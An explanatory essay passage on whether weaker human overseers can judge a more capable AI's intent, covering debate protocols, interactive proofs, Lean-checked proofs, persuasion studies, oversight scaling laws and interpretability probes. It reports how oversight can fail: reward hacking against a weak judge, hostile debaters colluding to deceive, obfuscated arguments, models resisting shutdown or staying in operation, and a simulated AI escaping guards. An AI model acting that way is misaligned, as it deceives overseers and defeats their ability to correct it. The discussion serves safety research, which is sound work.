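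Most of these divisions are arbitrary and useless to a model. Pierucci and colleagues say it is an open empirical question whether models rely on any that humans could not conceptualise. The same arithmetic applies to the brains of surgeons and lions, so it can't show that AI is harder to understand than surgeons or lions are.

### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy defines incomprehensibility as the inability to completely understand a fully accurate explanation, and he gives several further reasons to expect that people will fall short of complete understanding. He suggests that nobody could understand an idea requiring an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another and don't measure the difficulty of ideas. A score of 250 would also be ten standard deviations above average, far beyond the range in which the scale is meaningful.

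He also borrows a result about data compression, that no method can shorten every message without losing information. He applies it to explanations because a useful one has to be shorter than a complete copy of the system. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so the eight can't each be represented by a different shorter string. The same limit applies to coin tosses and human decisions, and people still explain their decisions by leaving things out. A surgeon who says "the wire was choking him" omits nearly everything that happened in her brain, but she gives her reason. Leaving things out becomes dangerous when a hostile system decides what to omit.

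Yampolskiy also draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements have no proof within a given system of axioms. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some correct decisions have no explanation. But the superintelligence couldn't find those proofs in that system either, so the theorem doesn't show a difference in ability between it and its overseers. Yampolskiy also warns that translating decisions into mathematics may not preserve their meaning.

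His most interesting comparison is with automata, the idealised machines that computer scientists use to classify problems. Each class can recognise patterns that defeat the simpler ones:

| Machine | Memory | A pattern it can recognise | A pattern it cannot recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A fixed number of internal states | An even number of brackets | Brackets that open and close correctly at any depth |
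| Pushdown automaton | An unlimited stack, with access only to the top item | Brackets that open and close correctly at any depth | Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order |
| Linear-bounded automaton | Working space in proportion to the length of the input | Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order | Computer programs that eventually stop |
| Turing machine | Unlimited tape | Computer programs that eventually stop | Computer programs that never stop |

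A finite automaton with a hundred states cannot keep track of brackets nested a thousand deep, no matter how fast or how long it runs. If people had the same kind of limit relative to a superintelligence, no amount of study would let them follow some of its explanations, and the lion would be a fair comparison.

It is hard to find a reason to put humans and superintelligences in different computational classes. A person working without paper and a data centre both have limited memory, so each is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. With unlimited paper or disks, both become equivalent to a Turing machine, which Alan Turing modelled on a human clerk calculating by hand. A superintelligence would belong to a higher class only if it could compute things that no Turing machine can. Mathematicians have described such "hypercomputers", but nobody has built one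 or knows whether physics allows it.

Yampolskiy grants that people with infinite time would in theory belong to the same class as a superintelligence, but says that they will fail "in practice". His example is a machine that can hold a trillion items in short-term memory, compared with about seven for a person. This is a vast difference in quantity, and he does not claim that a superintelligence would be a hypercomputer. The classes of automata differ in kind, so using them as an illustration makes his conclusion look more absolute than he says it is.

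### Understanding in time

A practical limit can still be severe. Suppose a chip carries out a thousand trillion steps per second, and a clerk with a pencil checks one step per second. Although the clerk and the chip belong to the same class of machine, the clerk would need about 32 million years to check one second of the chip's work.

People rarely need to retrace every step of a result to understand it, because a good explanation lets them skip most of the steps. A scholar from 1600 could not have invented a nuclear reactor, but with textbooks and several years of study he could probably have learned how one works. Other results may have no such explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, and in one of these positions the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Grandmasters can see that each move is legal but not why most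 of them are good, and there may be no explanation shorter than the full analysis. A superintelligence might understand that win no better than they do, so failing to understand something does not always indicate a capability gap.

If a decision is due on Friday, the overseer has to make it without understanding the relevant idea, whether that idea would take ten years to learn or is permanently beyond human minds. But if the idea can be learned, people have options that the lion lacks. They can postpone the decision, train specialists, or ask the system for a plan that they could understand by Friday. It may be hard to tell whether an idea can be learned, since a student who is still lost after three years could be close to understanding it or attempting the impossible.

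The number of decisions matters as well as their difficulty. Suppose a system makes a thousand important decisions a day, and a team of experts needs 30 days to understand each one. Keeping up would take 30,000 teams, even though humans could understand any one of the decisions.

Overseers could restrict the system to decisions that it can explain to them. Yampolskiy advises against this because the system would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, and doing so could itself be unsafe. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* likewise argues that if an AI's advantage comes from thinking in ways humans can't, it would lose that advantage by having to reason in ways they can follow. Both are right that the restriction would sometimes rule out better decisions. That loss may be too great for a patient who will die today without a treatment that nobody understands. But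 when people can manage with the second-best plan, the loss may be small compared with the benefit of avoiding a plan whose purpose they can't judge.

### Smaller gaps and different ones

Conitzer uses an analogy with humans and ants to imagine what aligning a superintelligence would involve. He suspects that many researchers on the subject have a different kind of system in mind, and he describes five possibilities.

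In the most reassuring of them, AI has *not much further to go*. It might surpass people in every subject but understand each one only as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as several generations could by working together. With effort and help, humans could still contribute usefully to its decisions. Conitzer sees little reason to believe that human intelligence is already close to a natural maximum, since humans appeared so recently. He finds it more plausible that language and culture will keep extending what people can understand, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond their reach. He notes that people still seem to lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it. Boudry's distinction weakens this example, because physicists use the theory with great success without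 that intuitive understanding.

An AI might instead have *special abilities*, such as overwhelming speed or skill at engineering, while understanding much of the world less well than people do. Conitzer imagines an AI that suddenly releases an organism that kills everybody, even though the AI could not keep itself running for more than a year. He finds this more realistic than the first possibility and thinks it could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. However, he cautions that methods for preventing such a disaster may not work on a true superintelligence. People might easily understand the intent of an AI with only special abilities and still be too slow to stop it.

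In *shallow imitation*, an AI becomes powerful by copying human behaviour very well, but occasionally makes an odd mistake that suggests it never understood what it was talking about. It could be dangerous because of its speed and scale, or because it gradually damages something society depends on. Conitzer is not sure this differs from special abilities, and suggests the two may lie on a spectrum. An overseer could go wrong here by looking for a hidden purpose that doesn't exist.

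Another possibility is AI that can build more powerful AI without being superintelligent itself. People might hope to understand this system and then rely on it to judge its successor. Conitzer thinks it would probably know as little as humans do about how things look to a superintelligence, though it might help somewhat. He adds that people could perhaps get the same help from a system that cannot build a successor, which would be safer.

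The last possibility is an AI that surpasses people intellectually but has *no access to human experience*. Conitzer compares it to the philosopher Frank Jackson's colour scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red. Such a system would lack knowledge that every human has. Conitzer admits that his comparison with ants becomes especially strained here, because the humans in it have experiences. The surgeon has experiences too, and knowing what pain is like is one reason she gives the lion an anaesthetic.

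### Hunger, pain and fear

The analogy may also make the overseer's task look too easy. Lions and surgeons are both mammals, whose common ancestor lived about 90 million years ago. Both get hungry and tired, avoid pain, fear death and protect their young. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that such shared drives let people guess what animals want even when they can't imagine what it is like to be them. People understand why a bird flies off or a bee stings somebody who swats at it, because they also run from danger and fight back.

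A machine as versatile as a person might share none of this with people. Minai points out that it would not be biological, would face different dangers, and need not have family ties or age on a similar timescale. It might also be able to copy and modify its own mind. He concludes that such machines will be much harder to understand than rats and chimpanzees, which scientists only partly understand after decades of research.

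Sharing drives with the surgeon does not help the lion much, however. The lion treats the dart as an attack partly because its fear serves to protect it from attacks, and a person who assumed that a machine must want what people want could make a similar mistake. Minai also believes that any generally intelligent agent will need certain drives, including curiosity and self-preservation. If he is right, people and machines would share some drives after all, and overseers could expect a machine to resist being switched off. But a benevolent machine and a hostile one might both have those drives, so overseers could learn little about its intent from them. Sharing the drives behind kindness, such as attachment to children and companions, would matter most, but a machine could be highly capable without them.

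Minai proposes building machines that work more like animals and teaching them values in stages, as parents teach children, so that humans and machines can form a workable understanding of each other's minds. He accepts that even deeply held values could fail under stress, as they do in people.

Today's models are not built this way, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In an essay written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this plausibly gives them many humanlike concepts. A model has to learn early in its training what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness", which makes these concepts more likely to shape its motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not make early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. Carlsmith adds that when models have misbehaved in tests, they have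 mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or staying in operation.

A language model may therefore be the reverse of the lion, which shares the surgeon's basic drives but not her concepts. Shared concepts make explanation possible, but as Carlsmith acknowledges, they don't guarantee goodwill. He also thinks that models' motives may turn out to be strange. Some of the reasoning that models produced in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that evaluates AI systems, struck him as coming from an alien mind.

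Researchers who examine the insides of models often find familiar concepts, but this may be due more to how they search than to the models themselves. Many of their methods require someone to name a concept first and then test whether the model represents it. Pierucci and colleagues compare the findings to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. The range of possible representations is vast, yet nearly everything researchers report looks human.

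Pierucci and colleagues also describe two accounts of why language models behave like people. In the first, training on text teaches a model to play many characters, and further training selects a helpful assistant from among them. Human psychology would then be a reasonable guide to the assistant's goals. In the second, named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, the underlying model is itself an agent with goals that may be alien, and it is only playing the assistant. People's experience of reading other people could then mislead them. Unlike the surgeon, who cannot imitate a lioness well enough to calm her patient, a language model will sound like a person whatever its goals are.

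Carlsmith thinks AI could be safe even if its motives were partly alien, as long as it reliably refused to act against human control. He points out that image-recognition programs can be reliable enough to use even though certain altered pictures fool them but not people. But mislabelling a photograph does limited harm, and he admits that strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with such motives.

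### More than one kind of intelligence

A 2026 essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus objects that comparisons with animals treat intelligence as a single quantity, like a liquid poured into a vessel "until it becomes our master". The essay also criticizes podcast guests for asking listeners to imagine being the animal without explaining which of the animal's properties they are assigning to whom. Imagining being a gorilla can convey helplessness, but it doesn't identify the abilities that would let a machine overpower people who resisted it.

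The essay contrasts two definitions of intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency at acquiring new skills, which good results on familiar tasks don't necessarily demonstrate. Bostrom uses the word to mean, roughly, skill at finding means to an end. A system could do well by one definition and badly by the other, and we can't tell from either whether it has interests of its own.

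The objection is a good one against anyone who argues from "smarter" to "unstoppable" without describing the steps between. It weakens the lion-and-surgeon argument less, because that argument assumes a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. But it does show that people could face a dangerous system long before a superintelligence, and that the system's strengths and weaknesses might not resemble those of any animal or person. The OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki, whom Pierucci and colleagues cite, similarly argues that no single scale can compare machine and human intelligence, because a system may exceed people in some respects and be different in others.

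Only some abilities directly affect whether people can judge a system's intent. A chess program can beat every human without posing this problem, because it cannot detect that anyone is judging it. A system with ordinary scientific ability would be much harder to judge if it were exceptionally good at persuading people and noticing when they were watching. Overseers therefore need to know how a system compares with them at deceiving and understanding people, and its overall intelligence may be a poor guide to that.

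An uneven gap does not guarantee safety either. The surgeon is slower and much weaker than the lion and would lose any fight at close quarters, but her one relevant advantage, a rifle that works from a distance, is enough to subdue it.

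## Can a weaker judge check a stronger system?

People can sometimes check an answer that they could not easily have found. Someone looking by hand for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 could try dividing by each prime number in turn, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. But anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap in effort grows with the size of the number. A phone can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time with today's computers.

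The checker doesn't have to trust whoever proposed the factors or know how they found them, because the multiplication comes out the same regardless. The lion would benefit greatly from a test like this, but it checks only an *answer*. An overseer may also need to judge an *action*, such as running a program or giving a patient a drug, or the *intent* behind it. A friend and an enemy would give the same factors of 8,051, so an overseer can't infer intent from the factors.

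Many correct answers have no such simple check. A driver can easily confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 200 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest possible.

### Catching a liar with random questions

In an *interactive proof*, a weak *verifier* tests the claims of a much stronger *prover* by asking questions that the prover can't predict. For example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a woman tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the colours differ, she will always know. If they don't, she can only guess, and she has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. Even if she were far cleverer than he is, she couldn't tell whether he had swapped two identical balls.

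Computer scientists have extended this trick to enormous calculations. Suppose a formula contains 100 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the verifier wants to know the sum of the formula's values over every combination. There are about 10 to the power of 30 combinations, far too many to add up. The prover states a total, and the verifier tests it as follows:

1. The prover sends a short polynomial, which is supposed to give the sum over the other 99 variables for any value of the first.
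2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total.
3. The verifier puts a random number from a huge range into the polynomial. The prover must now justify the result in the same way, using the second variable.
4. After the last variable, the verifier works out the formula once, using all the random numbers, and compares the result with the prover's.

A prover who states a false total has to send a false polynomial, or the verifier will catch the lie in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If the verifier picks at random from a trillion numbers, the false polynomial will almost certainly give a wrong value, and the prover then has another false claim to defend. Over 100 rounds, the chance of escaping detection is at most 300 in a trillion.

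In 1990 Adi Shamir used this method to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a verifier with limited time can settle by questioning a prover of unlimited power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. In both definitions, "limited" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE includes working out who can force a win in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, so a verifier who plays Hex badly could still catch a perfect player lying about who is winning.

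The theorem applies only to precisely stated problems, and it assumes the verifier never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the second assumption by making a person the verifier. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the first rate is 50 per cent and the second is 5 per cent, a liar has at most a 55 per cent chance of surviving each round, and about a 0.25 per cent chance of surviving ten. But this assumes the mistakes are independent. A person who misunderstands the rules in the same way every time may gain nothing from the extra rounds.

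### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematicians can already check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. People or AI systems can write the proof in Lean, a programming language, in enough detail for a small program to check every step. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra found the arguments. Humans then worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

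The manuscript has 249 pages, and few people could follow all of it. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no instances of "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. Without a proof checker like Lean, readers depend on experts. When OpenAI published attempts at ten other research problems that February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

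Someone still has to read the statement that the Lean proof proves. If a careless definition counted every odd number as prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The proof would be valid, but it would not settle Goldbach's conjecture. A proof with no "sorry" can also rely on an extra assumption that its author declared as an axiom, although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Readers have much less to check with Lean, but they still have to read the definitions. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs while crediting the mathematical arguments to the model.

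Engineers can certify some actions in a similar way. They can prove that a program controlling a chemical plant will never open two particular valves at once, if their model of the plant is accurate. The proof shows that the program's actions follow a rule that people chose in advance. It doesn't establish that the rule is good, or why the system that wrote the program designed it that way.

### Why "this is good for us" has no checker

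An overseer who wanted Lean to certify that a plan is good for people would first have to define "good for people" in formal terms. Suppose a hospital asks a system to reduce the share of patients who die within 30 days of surgery. The system could do this by turning away the sickest patients, and it could correctly prove that this terrible plan meets the target. A better definition would prevent this mistake, but the overseer would still have to foresee every other way to meet the target while harming people.

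People also disagree about what is good for them, for instance about how much privacy to give up for better health. Even if they agreed, a plan's effects would depend on how billions of people reacted to it over many years, and no formal model covers that.

Dividing the question into smaller ones may help, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of these will also be matters of judgment, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether a new AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Dividing a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

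Even a perfect test of whether a plan is good for people would assess only the action, not the intent behind it. The trafficker's plan to treat the lion's wound would pass, because the treatment is good for the lion.

### Debate before a weaker judge

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. One of the best-known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Each system therefore has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, whatever its goals outside the debate.

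Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large change to a piece of software:

1. One AI writes the change and claims that it works.
2. The other claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a particular input.
3. The first traces the calculation step by step to defend the function.
4. The second disputes a single step, saying that a borrowed piece of code behaves differently from what the first AI assumes.
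5. The first quotes the documentation for that code, and the second replies that the company runs a different version.
6. A human judge looks up which version the company runs.

The judge never has to read the whole program. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, Irving and his co-authors proved that with perfect play, a debate judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. The opponent, rather than the verifier's random questions, finds where a false argument fails.

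Real debaters don't play perfectly, so debate relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers preliminary support for this from debates on subjective questions. But the advantage described in its title comes from arguing for what a system believes, and those beliefs may be false. The debaters must also be real opponents. If both were hostile to people, they might do better by working together to deceive the judge, who would see them disagree only about something harmless.

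A judge can use debate to evaluate an answer, or an action if the question is whether to take it, but the winning system may have its own motives for giving the right answer.

### Arguments too tangled to fault

A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't say where. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In 2020, Beth Barnes described experiments with human debaters in which it arose. For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Her opponent can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal what they are.

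The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses a range, she divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. With one false claim among ten in each round, his chance of picking the false one six times in a row is one in a million.

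Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. The first AI, called the prover, still divides its argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and divides that claim further. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly.

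In each round, the prover earns points if it correctly predicted whether the estimator's figure was too high or too low, and loses points if it was wrong. Until the last round, the estimator's new probabilities determine whether its previous one was too high or too low. The points at stake increase each round, so an honest prover can recover its early losses when the estimator finally contradicts itself or the human judge.

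The prover can't benefit from a flaw it has hidden so well that it can't find it either. Suppose it makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Any claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

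The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- An honest prover can correctly answer every smaller claim it uses.
- The argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot greatly change the conclusion.
- The human's judgment in the last round is correct.
- Training brings both AIs close to their best strategies, with the estimator adapting to the prover.

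If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, flaws in a few of them will not reverse the majority, so an argument from the majority is stable. A mathematical proof lacks this stability because one false step can ruin it. Without a stable argument, the protocol will reject even a prover that is telling the truth, which produces false alarms rather than missed threats. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might use the proof checker Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

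An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. A version dated July 2026 corrects it. Under the corrected result, training rewards correct answers on average, but the judge may still get an individual question wrong. The method also doesn't protect against systematic mistakes by human judges.

### When people judge real debates

Early experiments usually gave the debaters something the judge lacked, such as a long story to quote from. In one, reported in Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 verdicts (about 17 per cent). Most errors in debates occurred because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In a comparison condition, each judge questioned a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer,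 and most errors occurred because the judge failed to get the key evidence out of it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier study of this kind, found that judges often erred by ending a debate too soon.

Hiding a story from the judge is a poor model of a capability gap, because a judge with time to read the story would not need the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Non-expert human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. The study had 507 participants across five conditions.

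Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. The debate result is encouraging but modest, since random guessing would score 50 per cent. Part of the gain may also be luck, because judges who are half guessing and happen to start at 41 per cent will tend to move back towards 50 on a second attempt.

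Combining the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, produced the best result, 65.3 per cent. Individual judges were also right more often when they were confident. In the pooled debate results, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they were that confident in only 28 per cent of verdicts.

The results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers left the judges' starting beliefs alone, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. This matters because people would not have time to judge millions of debates and would probably hand most of them to machines.

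In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about which suspect had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used one of four rhetorical tricks: longer speeches, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to influence how people judged the rest. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect, though none of the four had a clear effect on its own. The researchers kept only speeches that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure measures how vulnerable people are to manipulation that has already worked on an AI judge. That is reasonable to measure if training would teach debaters to use whatever works.

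In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using the smaller Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when they added a critic that was rewarded for convincing it that solutions were wrong. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 without it and 77.3 when training used the correct answers.

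But the critic needed a word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers noticed this because they had an answer key, which an overseer of a superintelligence would lack on the questions that matter most. Developers may have little practical experience with such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

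### A convincing explanation need not be true

Outside a formal debate, an overseer would probably start by asking the system to explain itself. A good explanation provides little or no evidence if the system could easily have produced an equally convincing false one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, each participant received £1 and could give some of it to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation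 by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and length. With that limit, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

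These conversations show that feeling convinced is weak evidence, though they were about policy and so don't measure how often people would believe a false account of a system's own plans. If true explanations convince an overseer 90 times in 100 and false ones 80 times, a convincing explanation raises the odds that it is true from even to only 9:8. The effects mostly faded within five to ten months, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers contacted again, but that would not help an overseer who gave the system new powers the same day.

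Overseers can make explanations more useful by limiting their length and asking for claims they can check. For example, a system that proposes changing a city's water treatment could predict the chlorine level at ten taps the following week. Correct predictions would support its account of how the water behaves. Overseers can use such checks to judge an answer and perhaps the action based on it, but a system planning to poison the water later could make the same predictions.

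### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model could train a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and with an added technique that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 probably already knew much of what it needed, and the weaker model's answers mainly showed it what task to perform.

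This method improves a system's answers but gives the overseer no way to check them afterwards. It also doesn't show what the system intends. A strong student could learn to give true answers or the answers its teacher would approve, and the two differ only where the teacher is wrong.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the capability gap. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They expressed the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points higher at a particular game should win it about ten times out of eleven. The gap here is in general ability, though, and the researchers estimated separately how that ability affects skill in each role.

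| Game | The overseer's task | What it judges | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player with a secret hostile role | Intent | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | Answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Action | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Action | 9.4% |

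Debate hardly helped at this gap, even though it had the highest score, because a judge who picked a side at random would score 50 per cent. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. The estimates fall further as the gap widens, with debate levelling off near 50 per cent.

The effect of greater ability varied by game. In debate, smarter judges did better, while smarter debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, smarter attackers won more often, mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers.

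Mafia is the only one of the four in which the overseer has to infer a hidden aim, but the task is easier than it would be in reality because the players know that exactly one of them is hostile, what that player wants, and that the game will end soon. The models were also only following instructions to deceive, and a system with its own reasons for deceiving might behave differently.

### Letting each generation check the next

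People could try to cross a large gap in small steps by checking a system slightly more capable than they are, then having that system check the next, and so on. The figures in the table already allow for this, because Engels and colleagues calculated them for the best number of steps.

Their formula can show why several steps may be better than one. Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage in the oversight game over an opponent of equal general ability, and loses one point of that advantage for every point by which the opponent is more capable. Suppose also that the target system is 600 points above the first overseer in general ability.

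| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 300 | 85% | 72% |
| 3 | 200 | 91% | 75% |
| 10 | 60 | 96% | 65% |

Each step is safer when it is smaller, but a longer chain has more places to fail. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally capable opponent to begin with, adding steps would only make failure more likely.

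A chain meant to preserve good intent needs every step to be highly reliable. If each step preserves it with probability 0.95, ten independent steps preserve it with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. To reach 0.95 for the whole chain, each step would need a probability of about 0.995. A hostile system that gets through also becomes the next overseer and can approve others like itself, so the chain can't be relied on to correct the mistake later.

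The calculation is too optimistic if the steps get harder. If the chance of success starts at 0.95 and drops by one percentage point with each generation, the probability that all ten steps succeed is about 0.37. The chance of success could drop if deception improves faster than detection, or if engineers calibrated their tests on early systems that were easy to read.

Errors would also be correlated if every generation used the same flawed test or learned from the same data. In an extreme case, the test has a 0.95 probability of working at all ten steps and otherwise fails at all ten. The chance of complete success is then 0.95, compared with about 0.60 if errors were independent. But the ten approvals together provide no more evidence than the first one alone.

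Shared errors are more clearly harmful when several judges check the same system. If three independent judges each miss a hostile system 5 per cent of the time, all three will miss it once in 8,000 cases. Three copies of one judge with the same blind spot will all miss it once in 20. Similarly, in Carro and colleagues' debates, discussion among seven judges drawn from different AI models raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not help. Among the copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

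An overseer could therefore use different kinds of judges and have people check some generations directly, though direct checks become harder as the gap grows. The figure of 0.95 is only an assumption, because nobody has measured how often one generation of AI would pass on good intent to the next. The experiments scored verdicts against an answer key or a role the researchers had assigned, and no such key exists for the goals a system acquires in training.

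## Can intent be read from a system's internals and its behaviour under test?

AI developers can study a model in two ways that the lion can't study the surgeon. They can record every number in the model's internal calculations, and they can rerun it from the same starting point as often as they like, changing one detail to see what it does differently. These methods can reveal the model's goals only if the developers know what the numbers mean and the model behaves in tests much as it would elsewhere.

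### Finding a concept inside a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and revises them layer by layer before it chooses the next word. *Interpretability* is the study of what these internal computations represent and do. One of its simplest tools is a *probe*. Researchers who want to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones might build one like this:

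1. They collect several thousand statements, half of them true and half false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. They give each number in the list a weight, and adjust the weights until the weighted total is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They try the weights on new statements about other subjects. If the true statements in the first set happened to be shorter, the probe may only have learned to measure length, and it will now fail.
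5. They push the activations in the direction that the weights pick out and see whether the model's answers change. If nothing changes, the model may contain the information without using it.

Another approach looks for *features*, which are recurring patterns in the activations. A second program learns to rebuild each list of activations by combining a few patterns from a large stock. Researchers read the passages that bring out a pattern most strongly, guess what it represents, and test the guess as in steps 4 and 5. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, though researchers still have to name them.

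Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the model's own vocabulary. They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and used it mainly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the activations would alter what the model was likely to say, at that point in the text and at every later one, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one text and keeps the words that a pattern tends to bring out in general. The reading for a list of activations *h* is

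> word scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*)

Here *J* is the average effect for that layer, "norm" rescales the result, and *W* is the model's table for converting its last layer into a score for every word or piece of a word. The highest scores give a short list of words the model is ready to output, whether or not it ever does. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation while it copied a sentence about an old painting, the list included "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

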